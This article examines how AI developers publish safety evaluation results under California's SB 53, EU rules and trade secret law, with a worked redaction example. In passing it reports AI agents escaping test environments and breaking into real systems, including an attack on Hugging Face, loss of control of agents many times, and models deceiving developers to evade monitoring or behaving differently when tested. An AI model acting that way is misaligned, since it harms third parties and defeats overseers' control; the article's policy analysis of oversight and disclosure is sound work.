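# Publishing AI safety evaluation results while protecting trade secrets

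## What safety evaluations contain and why developers withhold parts of them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, behaves unsafely, or will bypass its safeguards when a user pushes it to. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They run these tests before releasing a model and sometimes on models that only their own staff use. They publish many of the results but withhold others, because the details that make a test informative can also help a competitor or a criminal. Rules in California and the European Union now cover some of this publishing and let developers redact specified information.

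### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a biological test in enough detail for readers to follow it from the question to the decision.

Anthropic wanted to know whether the model crosses a threshold called CB-2. A model past that threshold could substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing a novel chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators choose a harmless task that requires the same skills. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, provided the task used here. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a number from an unexplained experiment. It has to predict the numbers for further sequences and then design new sequences that score as high as possible. The task is relevant to weapons because designing sequences is an early step in many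 routes to an enhanced pathogen or a new toxin. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the model cannot have memorised the answers in training.

Developers also choose which version of the model to test. They save snapshots throughout training and keep a "helpful-only" variant without the safeguards. Anthropic ran the RNA task on the final version. For several other biology tests, it used an earlier helpful-only snapshot because the finished model refuses dangerous questions, and refusals lower the score just as a lack of ability would.

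Evaluations also involve elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. Mythos 5.1 had eight attempts at the RNA task, each with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, standard scientific software and a million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). In a second condition, Anthropic gave it eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, 24 hours and two million tokens, and it did better on every measure. The model was the same in both conditions, so a reader who sees only its score, and not the resources it was given, cannot tell how much ability the test missed.

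Dyno graded prediction and design. The prediction score is a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the unseen sequences in exactly the order of their measured values and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. The design score is the true value of the best sequence the model proposed. For comparison, Dyno had results from 57 people at the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set a lower threshold at the 75th percentile of their scores and a higher one at the best score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold for both prediction and design, and one of its attempts beat the best human score for prediction.

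Even so, Anthropic decided that the model does not cross CB-2. It treated the RNA task as an early warning and gave a lot of weight to red teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model and rate what they receive. On a scale of usefulness from 0 to 4, the biologists gave a median of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about level with a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and no expert gave it a 4, the score for world-leading insight. Reviewers found few novel ideas in the model's answers, which also tended to reassure users despite real obstacles. Anthropic concedes that these weaknesses may be worse in the helpful-only version that the experts used, and that this lowers its confidence somewhat. It kept the previous model's extra restrictions on biology research.

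The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons for people with only basic technical training. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 mark. Anthropic does not claim to be sure that the model crosses CB-1, but treats the model as though it does. The company therefore uses real-time filters and access controls, and offers a bounty to anyone who finds a way around them.

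In both cases, the judgement was based on a number. To check the judgement, an outsider needs the model version, the elicitation budget, the rubric and the raters' complaints as well as the number.

### Where the results appear

The system card is the document that most people see. A developer publishes it with a model to describe the model's tests, results and safeguards. The system card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It is public, and its readers include customers, journalists and independent researchers.

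A risk report is a periodic account of the risks from all of a developer's models, including some that the public cannot use. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says the August 2026 report covered an internal model called Model 2, which is apparently stronger than any model on sale and which the company does not plan to release. System cards come out with releases, so someone who read only those would not have learned about Model 2. The full risk report goes to the chief executive, the board, a separate oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees, while the public gets a redacted version.

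Outside evaluators also write reports. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, and Anthropic had written that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that this summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". Readers of the public text could not have caught the miscount, and METR knew of it only because Anthropic had told it privately that one participant never directly answered the question. An updated version of the review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, assumes that Anthropic will correct the text. METR also saw the survey questions and noticed that the lowest probability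 participants could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%. It judged the evidence in the risk report inadequate, but agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on other evidence.

The audience for these outside reports includes legislators, regulators and, above all, the developer. It is hard to establish whether developers act on them. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific public response from the company. Some developers may have fixed problems without saying so publicly, which this method cannot detect.

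### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. No office registers it, and its protection has no fixed term. A recipe, a customer list or a training method can be a trade secret.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that derives independent economic value from not being generally known or easy to find out. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction, also requires that the information actually be secret, which the statute leaves implicit.

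European law is similar. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) explains that protection varied widely between member states until 2016, when the Trade Secrets Directive gave them their first common definition. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know and cannot readily access, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

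Under both definitions, publication ends the protection. A developer that publishes its elicitation method in a system card cannot later use trade secret law to stop a rival from copying it. Cautious lawyers tend to favor redaction because a developer can publish withheld material later but cannot make published material secret again. Showing the same material to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement does not end the protection in this way, since such agreements are an ordinary means of keeping a secret. Anthropic's policy accordingly gives outside reviewers in its formal process nearly everything. Anthropic may withhold material from them only where the law forbids sharing it or where sharing would endanger its legal right to treat the material as confidential.

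The protection is also limited, because a person who studies or tests a product on public sale lawfully acquires whatever they learn from it, according to a summary of the Directive by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Anyone can question a released model and record the answers, so a developer can realistically keep secret only what outsiders cannot reach, such as unreleased snapshots, training methods and how it runs its own tests.

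### Four reasons for withholding

Developers withhold some information because it has commercial value, which trade secret law exists to protect. Anthropic's policy mentions technical details of its models, training methods and other confidential business information, and it bars outside reviewers from disclosing details such as a model's architecture, size or cost. A rival could copy a method or use the figures to infer the company's plans.

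The danger of misuse is a reason to withhold parts of an evaluation even when they have no commercial value. One test of Mythos 5.1 measured whether the model can design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus and still get past the checks at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic published the result, which was that the model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Publishing the successful design would be reckless, even if every competitor already had it.

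Developers also need to protect their own systems. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without any safeguards. Knowing how the company guards the weights and which logs nobody reads would help the thief. The contents list of Anthropic's first full Risk Report, published in February 2026, includes a section on the security of model weights. The entry directly above it is an appendix with even its title removed. Some security details might also legally qualify as trade secrets, but developers withhold them to guard against thieves rather than competitors.

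Developers may also withhold results to avoid embarrassment or legal exposure, since testing can reveal facts that damage them, but no developer lists this among its reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, broke into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, how close a model came to obtaining funds, and what task prompts the models had received. A developer might decline to release those prompts because they are valuable, because they are dangerous, or because they would hurt its case in court, and outsiders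 can't tell which from the refusal alone.

Companies sometimes publish information that embarrasses them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic itself disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi credited the company with revealing alarming material that it did not have to reveal, presuming that it was not silently omitting the worst of it. Neither he nor any other reader of the public version can check that presumption.

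Redaction statements, in which developers explain what they have removed from a published document, tend not to separate the reasons for removal. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed some text because the text would increase the risk of misuse or was commercially sensitive, to a degree that the public benefit did not justify. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly the same sentence. Readers cannot tell from either sentence which reason applies to which redaction. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and to justify it briefly where possible, though it warns that many of these justifications will be very high-level.

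The reason for withholding information affects who can safely read it. A regulator, or an evaluator who does not compete with the developer, can read a commercial secret without harming the developer. Instructions for making a weapon should be shared with far fewer people, regardless of who they work for. Avoiding embarrassment is not a valid reason for secrecy, though it seems much more legitimate when listed alongside the other two.

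### The two problems

Sorting the reasons for withholding information does not solve most of the difficulty, because commercially valuable information is often also safety information. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for automating AI research partly because the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress attributable to AI. It removed many of those measures from the public risk report because it considered them sensitive. Anyone who wants to check the conclusion needs these figures, but publishing them would also reveal to competitors how much faster Anthropic's research is going.

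Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. But this requirement applies only if Anthropic has already judged the model to be over the automated-research threshold. Anthropic bases that judgement partly on the withheld measures, so if it concludes that a model is below the threshold, no outside review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review earlier but, as Zvi noted, it did not do so for the August report.

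A company that must publish what it finds may also prefer not to look. Anthropic found its three break-ins by going back through 141,006 test runs, and then faced bad press and letters from Congress. A less scrupulous company could decide not to review its old logs. Under-testing, where a company runs fewer or weaker tests so as to have less to disclose, leaves no record of the results it avoided, whereas selective reporting, where it runs the tests and publishes only the favourable results, leaves records that an auditor or a court might find. There are also honest reasons to skip a test. Anthropic states in the Mythos 5.1 card that it did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had passed the best human results on many of them and the scores were no longer very informative. That reason is sensible, but a company that feared the result could give the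 same one.

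## What developers must publish and what the rules let them redact

How tempted a company is to skip a test depends partly on how much of the result it must publish. Many of the leading developers are based in California, where the main law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It requires developers to publish summaries of their most serious risk assessments and allows redactions on five grounds. It also requires them to send some information to a state office that keeps it confidential. New York, Illinois and the European Union have their own rules, and Congress is considering a bill that would determine how much effect the state laws still have.

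### What SB 53 requires developers to publish

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can become covered by continuing to train a model it already has. Most of the important duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

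SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Among other things, the framework covers how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The company chooses its own thresholds, but it breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

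Test results appear in a second document, the transparency report, which is due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card that contains all this information.

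The word "summaries" in SB 53 gives developers a lot of discretion. They don't have to identify the model snapshot they tested, state the elicitation budget or publish the grading rubric. The law encourages them to match or exceed the industry's best practices but doesn't require it. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 goes well beyond the minimum, and the company could probably cut most of it without breaking this provision. A developer that ran a weak test and summarised it honestly would also comply, unless its own framework had promised a stronger one.

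The duty to publish a transparency report also depends on whether the developer releases the model. A model that only the developer's staff use does not need one, and giving an outside evaluator access for testing does not count as release. SB 53 would therefore not have required one for Anthropic's internal Model 2.

### What goes only to the state

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. State officials may therefore hear about a dangerous internal model long before the public does, but they receive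 only a summary, and the law gives them no explicit power to demand the full assessment.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are also exempt from the public records law, but from 2027 the office must give the Legislature an anonymised annual summary.

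The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

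This definition matters because in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A break-in that injures nobody would probably be reportable only if it involved the kind of deception the definition covers or caused catastrophic damage. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

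SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. No contract can stop them from telling the state's Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection is probably the most practical check on redaction, because the people who worked on an assessment know what the company removed from it.

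### What a developer may redact

Under SB 53, a developer may redact only what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer decides what to redact, and no official has to approve the redactions before publication. SB 53 does not define a trade secret, so existing trade secret law would presumably govern a dispute over a trade secret redaction.

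The published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 has a catch-all sentence about misuse and commercial sensitivity, which arguably gives a justification but does not identify the kind of information removed. The limit on what must be described is sensible, because a full description of a redacted weapon design could be nearly as dangerous as the design, but it also gives companies a respectable excuse to be vague.

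The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years and could lawfully delete it after that. It does not have to give a copy to the state, so an investigator would have to ask the developer for the information.

A larger gap in the clause is that it applies only to redactions, so it places the greatest burden on developers that write the most to begin with. A developer that blacks out three pages of a detailed report has to explain why, while one that leaves the same material out of a short summary does not have to explain anything.

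SB 53's one safeguard against misleading omissions is its ban on frontier developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A summary that reported three reassuring tests and left out an alarming fourth might well break this rule. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the Attorney General would need evidence of what the company knew.

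Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53.

### New York, Illinois and California's new auditors

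New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreed version in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.

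California has instead started to regulate the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. A designated auditor may take payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

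These auditors must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report that summarises their own standards and methods and describes changes in their funding or governance that bear on their independence. The report does not have to include any findings about models. SB 813 copies SB 53's redaction clause almost word for word, including the five-year period, but uses it to protect the auditor's methods. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so if the agency uses all the time it has, the public will not see a report before 2029.

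SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these auditors, but it offers a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

The second bill, AB 1405, became law as Chapter 178 of the 2026 statutes, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. A March 2026 draft also barred auditors from disclosing information without authorisation, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. Such a rule would make developers more willing to open their records, but it would also let them control whether anyone else learns what the auditor found.

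### The European Union

European officials see more than Californian ones do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale dangers that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed.

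Signatories send a full model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They publish a summary only if, and as far as, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the test results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove material that would undermine those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

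Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they receive, including trade secrets and source code. This makes it easier for a company to hand over the complete report. Under the Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

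The European arrangement lets someone outside the company compare the public summary with the original, but the public may get no summary if the developer decides that publishing one would not help with systemic risk. California guarantees the public a summary for every model that a large developer releases, though no official automatically receives the document it summarizes.

### California's suit against OpenAI

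California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in the first case a state has brought over the AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of its Civil Code, on public nuisances. Neither statute requires companies to publish safety tests.

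The case still has a lot to do with disclosure. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the state alleges OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A company can therefore face legal trouble over reassuring descriptions of its testing even if no statute specifies what it must publish. This creates an unfortunate incentive to publish less, because prosecutors then have fewer statements to use against the company.

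The dispute also involves redaction. The Attorney General had been investigating for months and served OpenAI with a subpoena in October about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. If these allegations are accurate, even a law enforcement agency with subpoena power has struggled to get the full text.

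OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports. He added that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing such incidents in September and promised to err on the side of transparency. But Reuters notes that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

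The state is seeking a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The $2,500 penalty is far below SB 53's maximum, though the total depends on how many violations the state can prove. No court had ruled on the claims when International Business Times UK reported on the filing.

Four advocacy groups had filed their own suit four days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, but they can sue under the older consumer law.

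### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

No federal statute yet overrides these state laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

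Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable, so a company that published none of its auditor's findings would face no penalty under it.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that is, on paper, much tougher than SB 53. It would require large developers to disclose, before releasing a model, the risks they assessed, the results and their response. Auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would check the companies every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

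In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's catastrophic-risk provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so a state probably could not require developers to publish their elicitation budgets.

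Trahan changed course in November, releasing an outline that would let state laws survive if they were more protective than the federal bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished at the end of that month. Someone would have to decide what "more protective" means, which is not obvious for redaction. A state rule that makes companies publish more about a biological test might protect the public by exposing weak testing or endanger it by spreading dangerous details.

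The industry's main argument for a single standard is cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. That is a weak objection to SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the next Congress may prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed. Any state or federal statute would also have to respect constitutional limits on forced disclosure.

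### The redaction clauses compared

| Rule | Document | Permitted grounds for removal | What the public version must contain | Who holds the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer's framework and transparency report | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with federal or state law | The character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The developer, for five years |
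| California SB 813 | Designated auditor's annual report on its own methods and independence | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with federal or state law | The same description as under SB 53 | The auditor, for five years |
| EU Code of Practice | Summary of the developer's model report, where publication is necessary | Protecting the safeguards, sensitive commercial information | High-level descriptions of the test results and safeguards | The AI Office receives the full report |

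## Deciding which parts of an evaluation are trade secrets

SB 53 lets a developer redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets but leaves the developer to work out what that covers. A developer that marks whole pages as confidential will hide a lot of material with no commercial value. It can avoid this by dividing the report into small items, down to single numbers where possible, and deciding whether each one is a trade secret.

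### How to sort an item

For each part of an evaluation, the developer needs to ask what a rival could do with it, whether rivals already know it or could measure it on the public model, and whether a reader needs it to judge the risk.

A developer that wants to withhold an item as a trade secret should describe something specific rivals could do with it, such as running a copied prompt on their own model or bringing forward a launch because a stronger competitor is coming. Saying that the item would help competitors is too vague, since almost any fact about a company helps its competitors a little. If nobody can describe a specific use, or if rivals can easily get the information anyway, the developer has no good trade secret claim and should publish the item.

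An item can be a trade secret whether or not readers need it, but their need affects how the developer should handle it. If readers don't need the secret, the developer can remove it and state what kind of information was removed. If they do need it, the developer can publish a less precise version and show the exact one to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

Dangerous material needs a separate check, and a result doesn't qualify for protection just because it is embarrassing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company, has a similar rule in its terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

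### Scores and trends

The final score of a released model is rarely a secret. A rival can buy access to the model and run the test, or a similar one if the test is private. Nobody can build a better model just from knowing that this one answered 71% of a private test's questions correctly. Readers need the score more than almost anything else in the report, so the developer should publish it exactly. The same goes for the score of a helpful-only variant. Outsiders can't reproduce that score, but they also can't do much with it.

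Outsiders can't measure an unreleased model. One score from such a model reveals that it exists and roughly how good it is. A series of dated scores is much more useful to a rival, who can estimate how fast the company's models are improving and when its next release is likely to overtake the rival's own.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had a chart of this kind that included unreleased models under code names. A forum user, dprkay, soon noted in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones, and took them to be different snapshots of the same underlying models. The scores differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay converted into about three weeks of progress at the current pace. These guesses may be wrong, but a competitor's staff could make better ones.

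Safety researchers and rivals want the trend for much the same reason, to know how soon more capable models will arrive. One compromise is to publish a rate of change without the scores and dates behind it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Publishing only that figure would have let the public know that progress had sped up without helping anyone work out which models share a base. The figure also doesn't reveal the causes, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive and a roadmap for others, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

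### Test materials, methods and failures

**Test questions** can be expensive to write, but the main reason to keep them private is that later models may train on published questions and then answer from memory. The developer can instead publish the number of questions, the grading rule and an example or two.

The questions may also belong to somebody else, like the RNA sequences that Dyno supplied to Anthropic. SB 53 refers to "the frontier developer's trade secrets", which may not include a supplier's. Andrea Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, suggests that a developer might instead justify redactions as necessary to comply with federal or state law, though it is unclear how much redaction that would allow. A developer might breach its confidentiality agreement by redacting too little, or SB 53 by redacting too much. Martinez recommends that companies write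 the required safety disclosures into their confidentiality agreements.

**Elicitation methods** are much closer to recipes, because a rival could use a good set of prompts or a program that coordinates several copies of a model to improve its own product. Readers mostly need to know how hard the developer tried, so the developer should publish the number of attempts, the kinds of tools used, the hours of staff time and whether the score was still rising when work stopped. It can keep the prompts and code secret.

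Computing budgets for tests reveal little about how the developer built the model, and Anthropic published the token and time limits for its RNA task. Training budgets are more sensitive because a rival could use them to estimate a model's size and cost. Readers seldom need the exact training budget to interpret a biology score.

**Training data and methods** have the strongest claim to secrecy of anything in the report, but readers still need a few facts about them, such as whether the test questions leaked into the training data and whether the developer filtered out dangerous biology content. The report can state each fact in a sentence. Some facts about the data will already be public because a California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of their training datasets.

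**Reasoning transcripts** contain the text a model generates while it works through a problem. A rival with enough of them could train its own model to imitate the reasoning. But readers may need to see some of them if the evaluation's conclusion depends on why the model did something, such as whether it refused a task because it noticed it was being tested. The developer can publish excerpts along with the rule it used to choose them, since otherwise it could pick the most reassuring ones. An outside evaluator can read the rest.

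Safeguard designs are usually security information rather than trade secrets, because an attacker could use a filter's exact settings to get around it. The developer can still publish what the filter is supposed to block and how often testers got past it. Hiding the failure rate mostly keeps it from honest readers, since outsiders can attack the released model anyway.

**Failed approaches** can be trade secrets too. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most American states based their trade secret laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process does not work. A rival that learned of a failed training method could save months. But readers need to know about failures in the safety work itself. If the developer tried four ways of eliciting an ability and three broke down for technical reasons, the score may be too low. Readers also need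 to know if the developer tried a safeguard and abandoned it while the model stayed in use.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented developer has tested an invented model called Tern 4 and written this paragraph for its internal report:

> We tested Tern 4 on 240 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, which Larkfield Bio wrote for us. A helpful-only snapshot from training step 410,000 answered 71% correctly. The median score of 38 virologists was 52%, and our threshold is 75%. The model had nine attempts at each question and 3.1 million tokens. It used a planner that splits each problem into parts and has three copies of the model vote on the answers. Fine-tuning on 12,000 solved laboratory problems raised the score from 63% to 71%. Our two previous internal models, finished in March and June, scored 48% and 60%. We conclude that Tern 4 does not cross the threshold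 but that its successor probably will.

A nervous lawyer might turn it into this:

> We tested Tern 4 on [redacted] questions about [redacted]. It scored [redacted], which is below our threshold of [redacted]. [Five sentences redacted.] We conclude that Tern 4 does not cross the threshold.

This version is accurate but leaves out everything that should worry the reader. The model scored only four points below the threshold, and fine-tuning had just added eight points, so a bit more fine-tuning might have taken it over. The lawyer also cut the warning about the next model, which is awkward for the company but of little use to a rival.

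The developer could publish this instead:

> We tested a helpful-only version of Tern 4, taken from late in training, on more than 200 unpublished questions from an outside company about troubleshooting virology experiments. The model answered 71% correctly. The median score of 38 virologists was 52%, and our threshold is 75%. The model had 5 to 10 attempts at each question, 1 to 5 million tokens and a planning tool. Fine-tuning on similar problems raised the score by 5 to 10 points, and more fine-tuning might raise it further. Each of our last two models scored 10 to 15 points higher than the one before. We conclude that Tern 4 does not cross the threshold but that its successor probably will. We removed the design of the planning tool, the fine-tuning data, and the exact scores and dates of earlier models because competitors could use them. Our conclusion does not depend on these details.

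The final score, the human score and the threshold are still exact, while figures for the elicitation and the earlier models are given as ranges. A rival can work out that the previous model scored between 56% and 61%, but not when the developer finished it or how the planner works.

Ranges can mislead when the true value is close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the central estimate in its private report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If Tern 4 had scored 74.6%, "below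 75%" would have the same problem. A developer should therefore choose its ranges before it sees the results, and publish the distance to the threshold whenever the result is close.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information about biological evaluations into three tiers according to who should see it.

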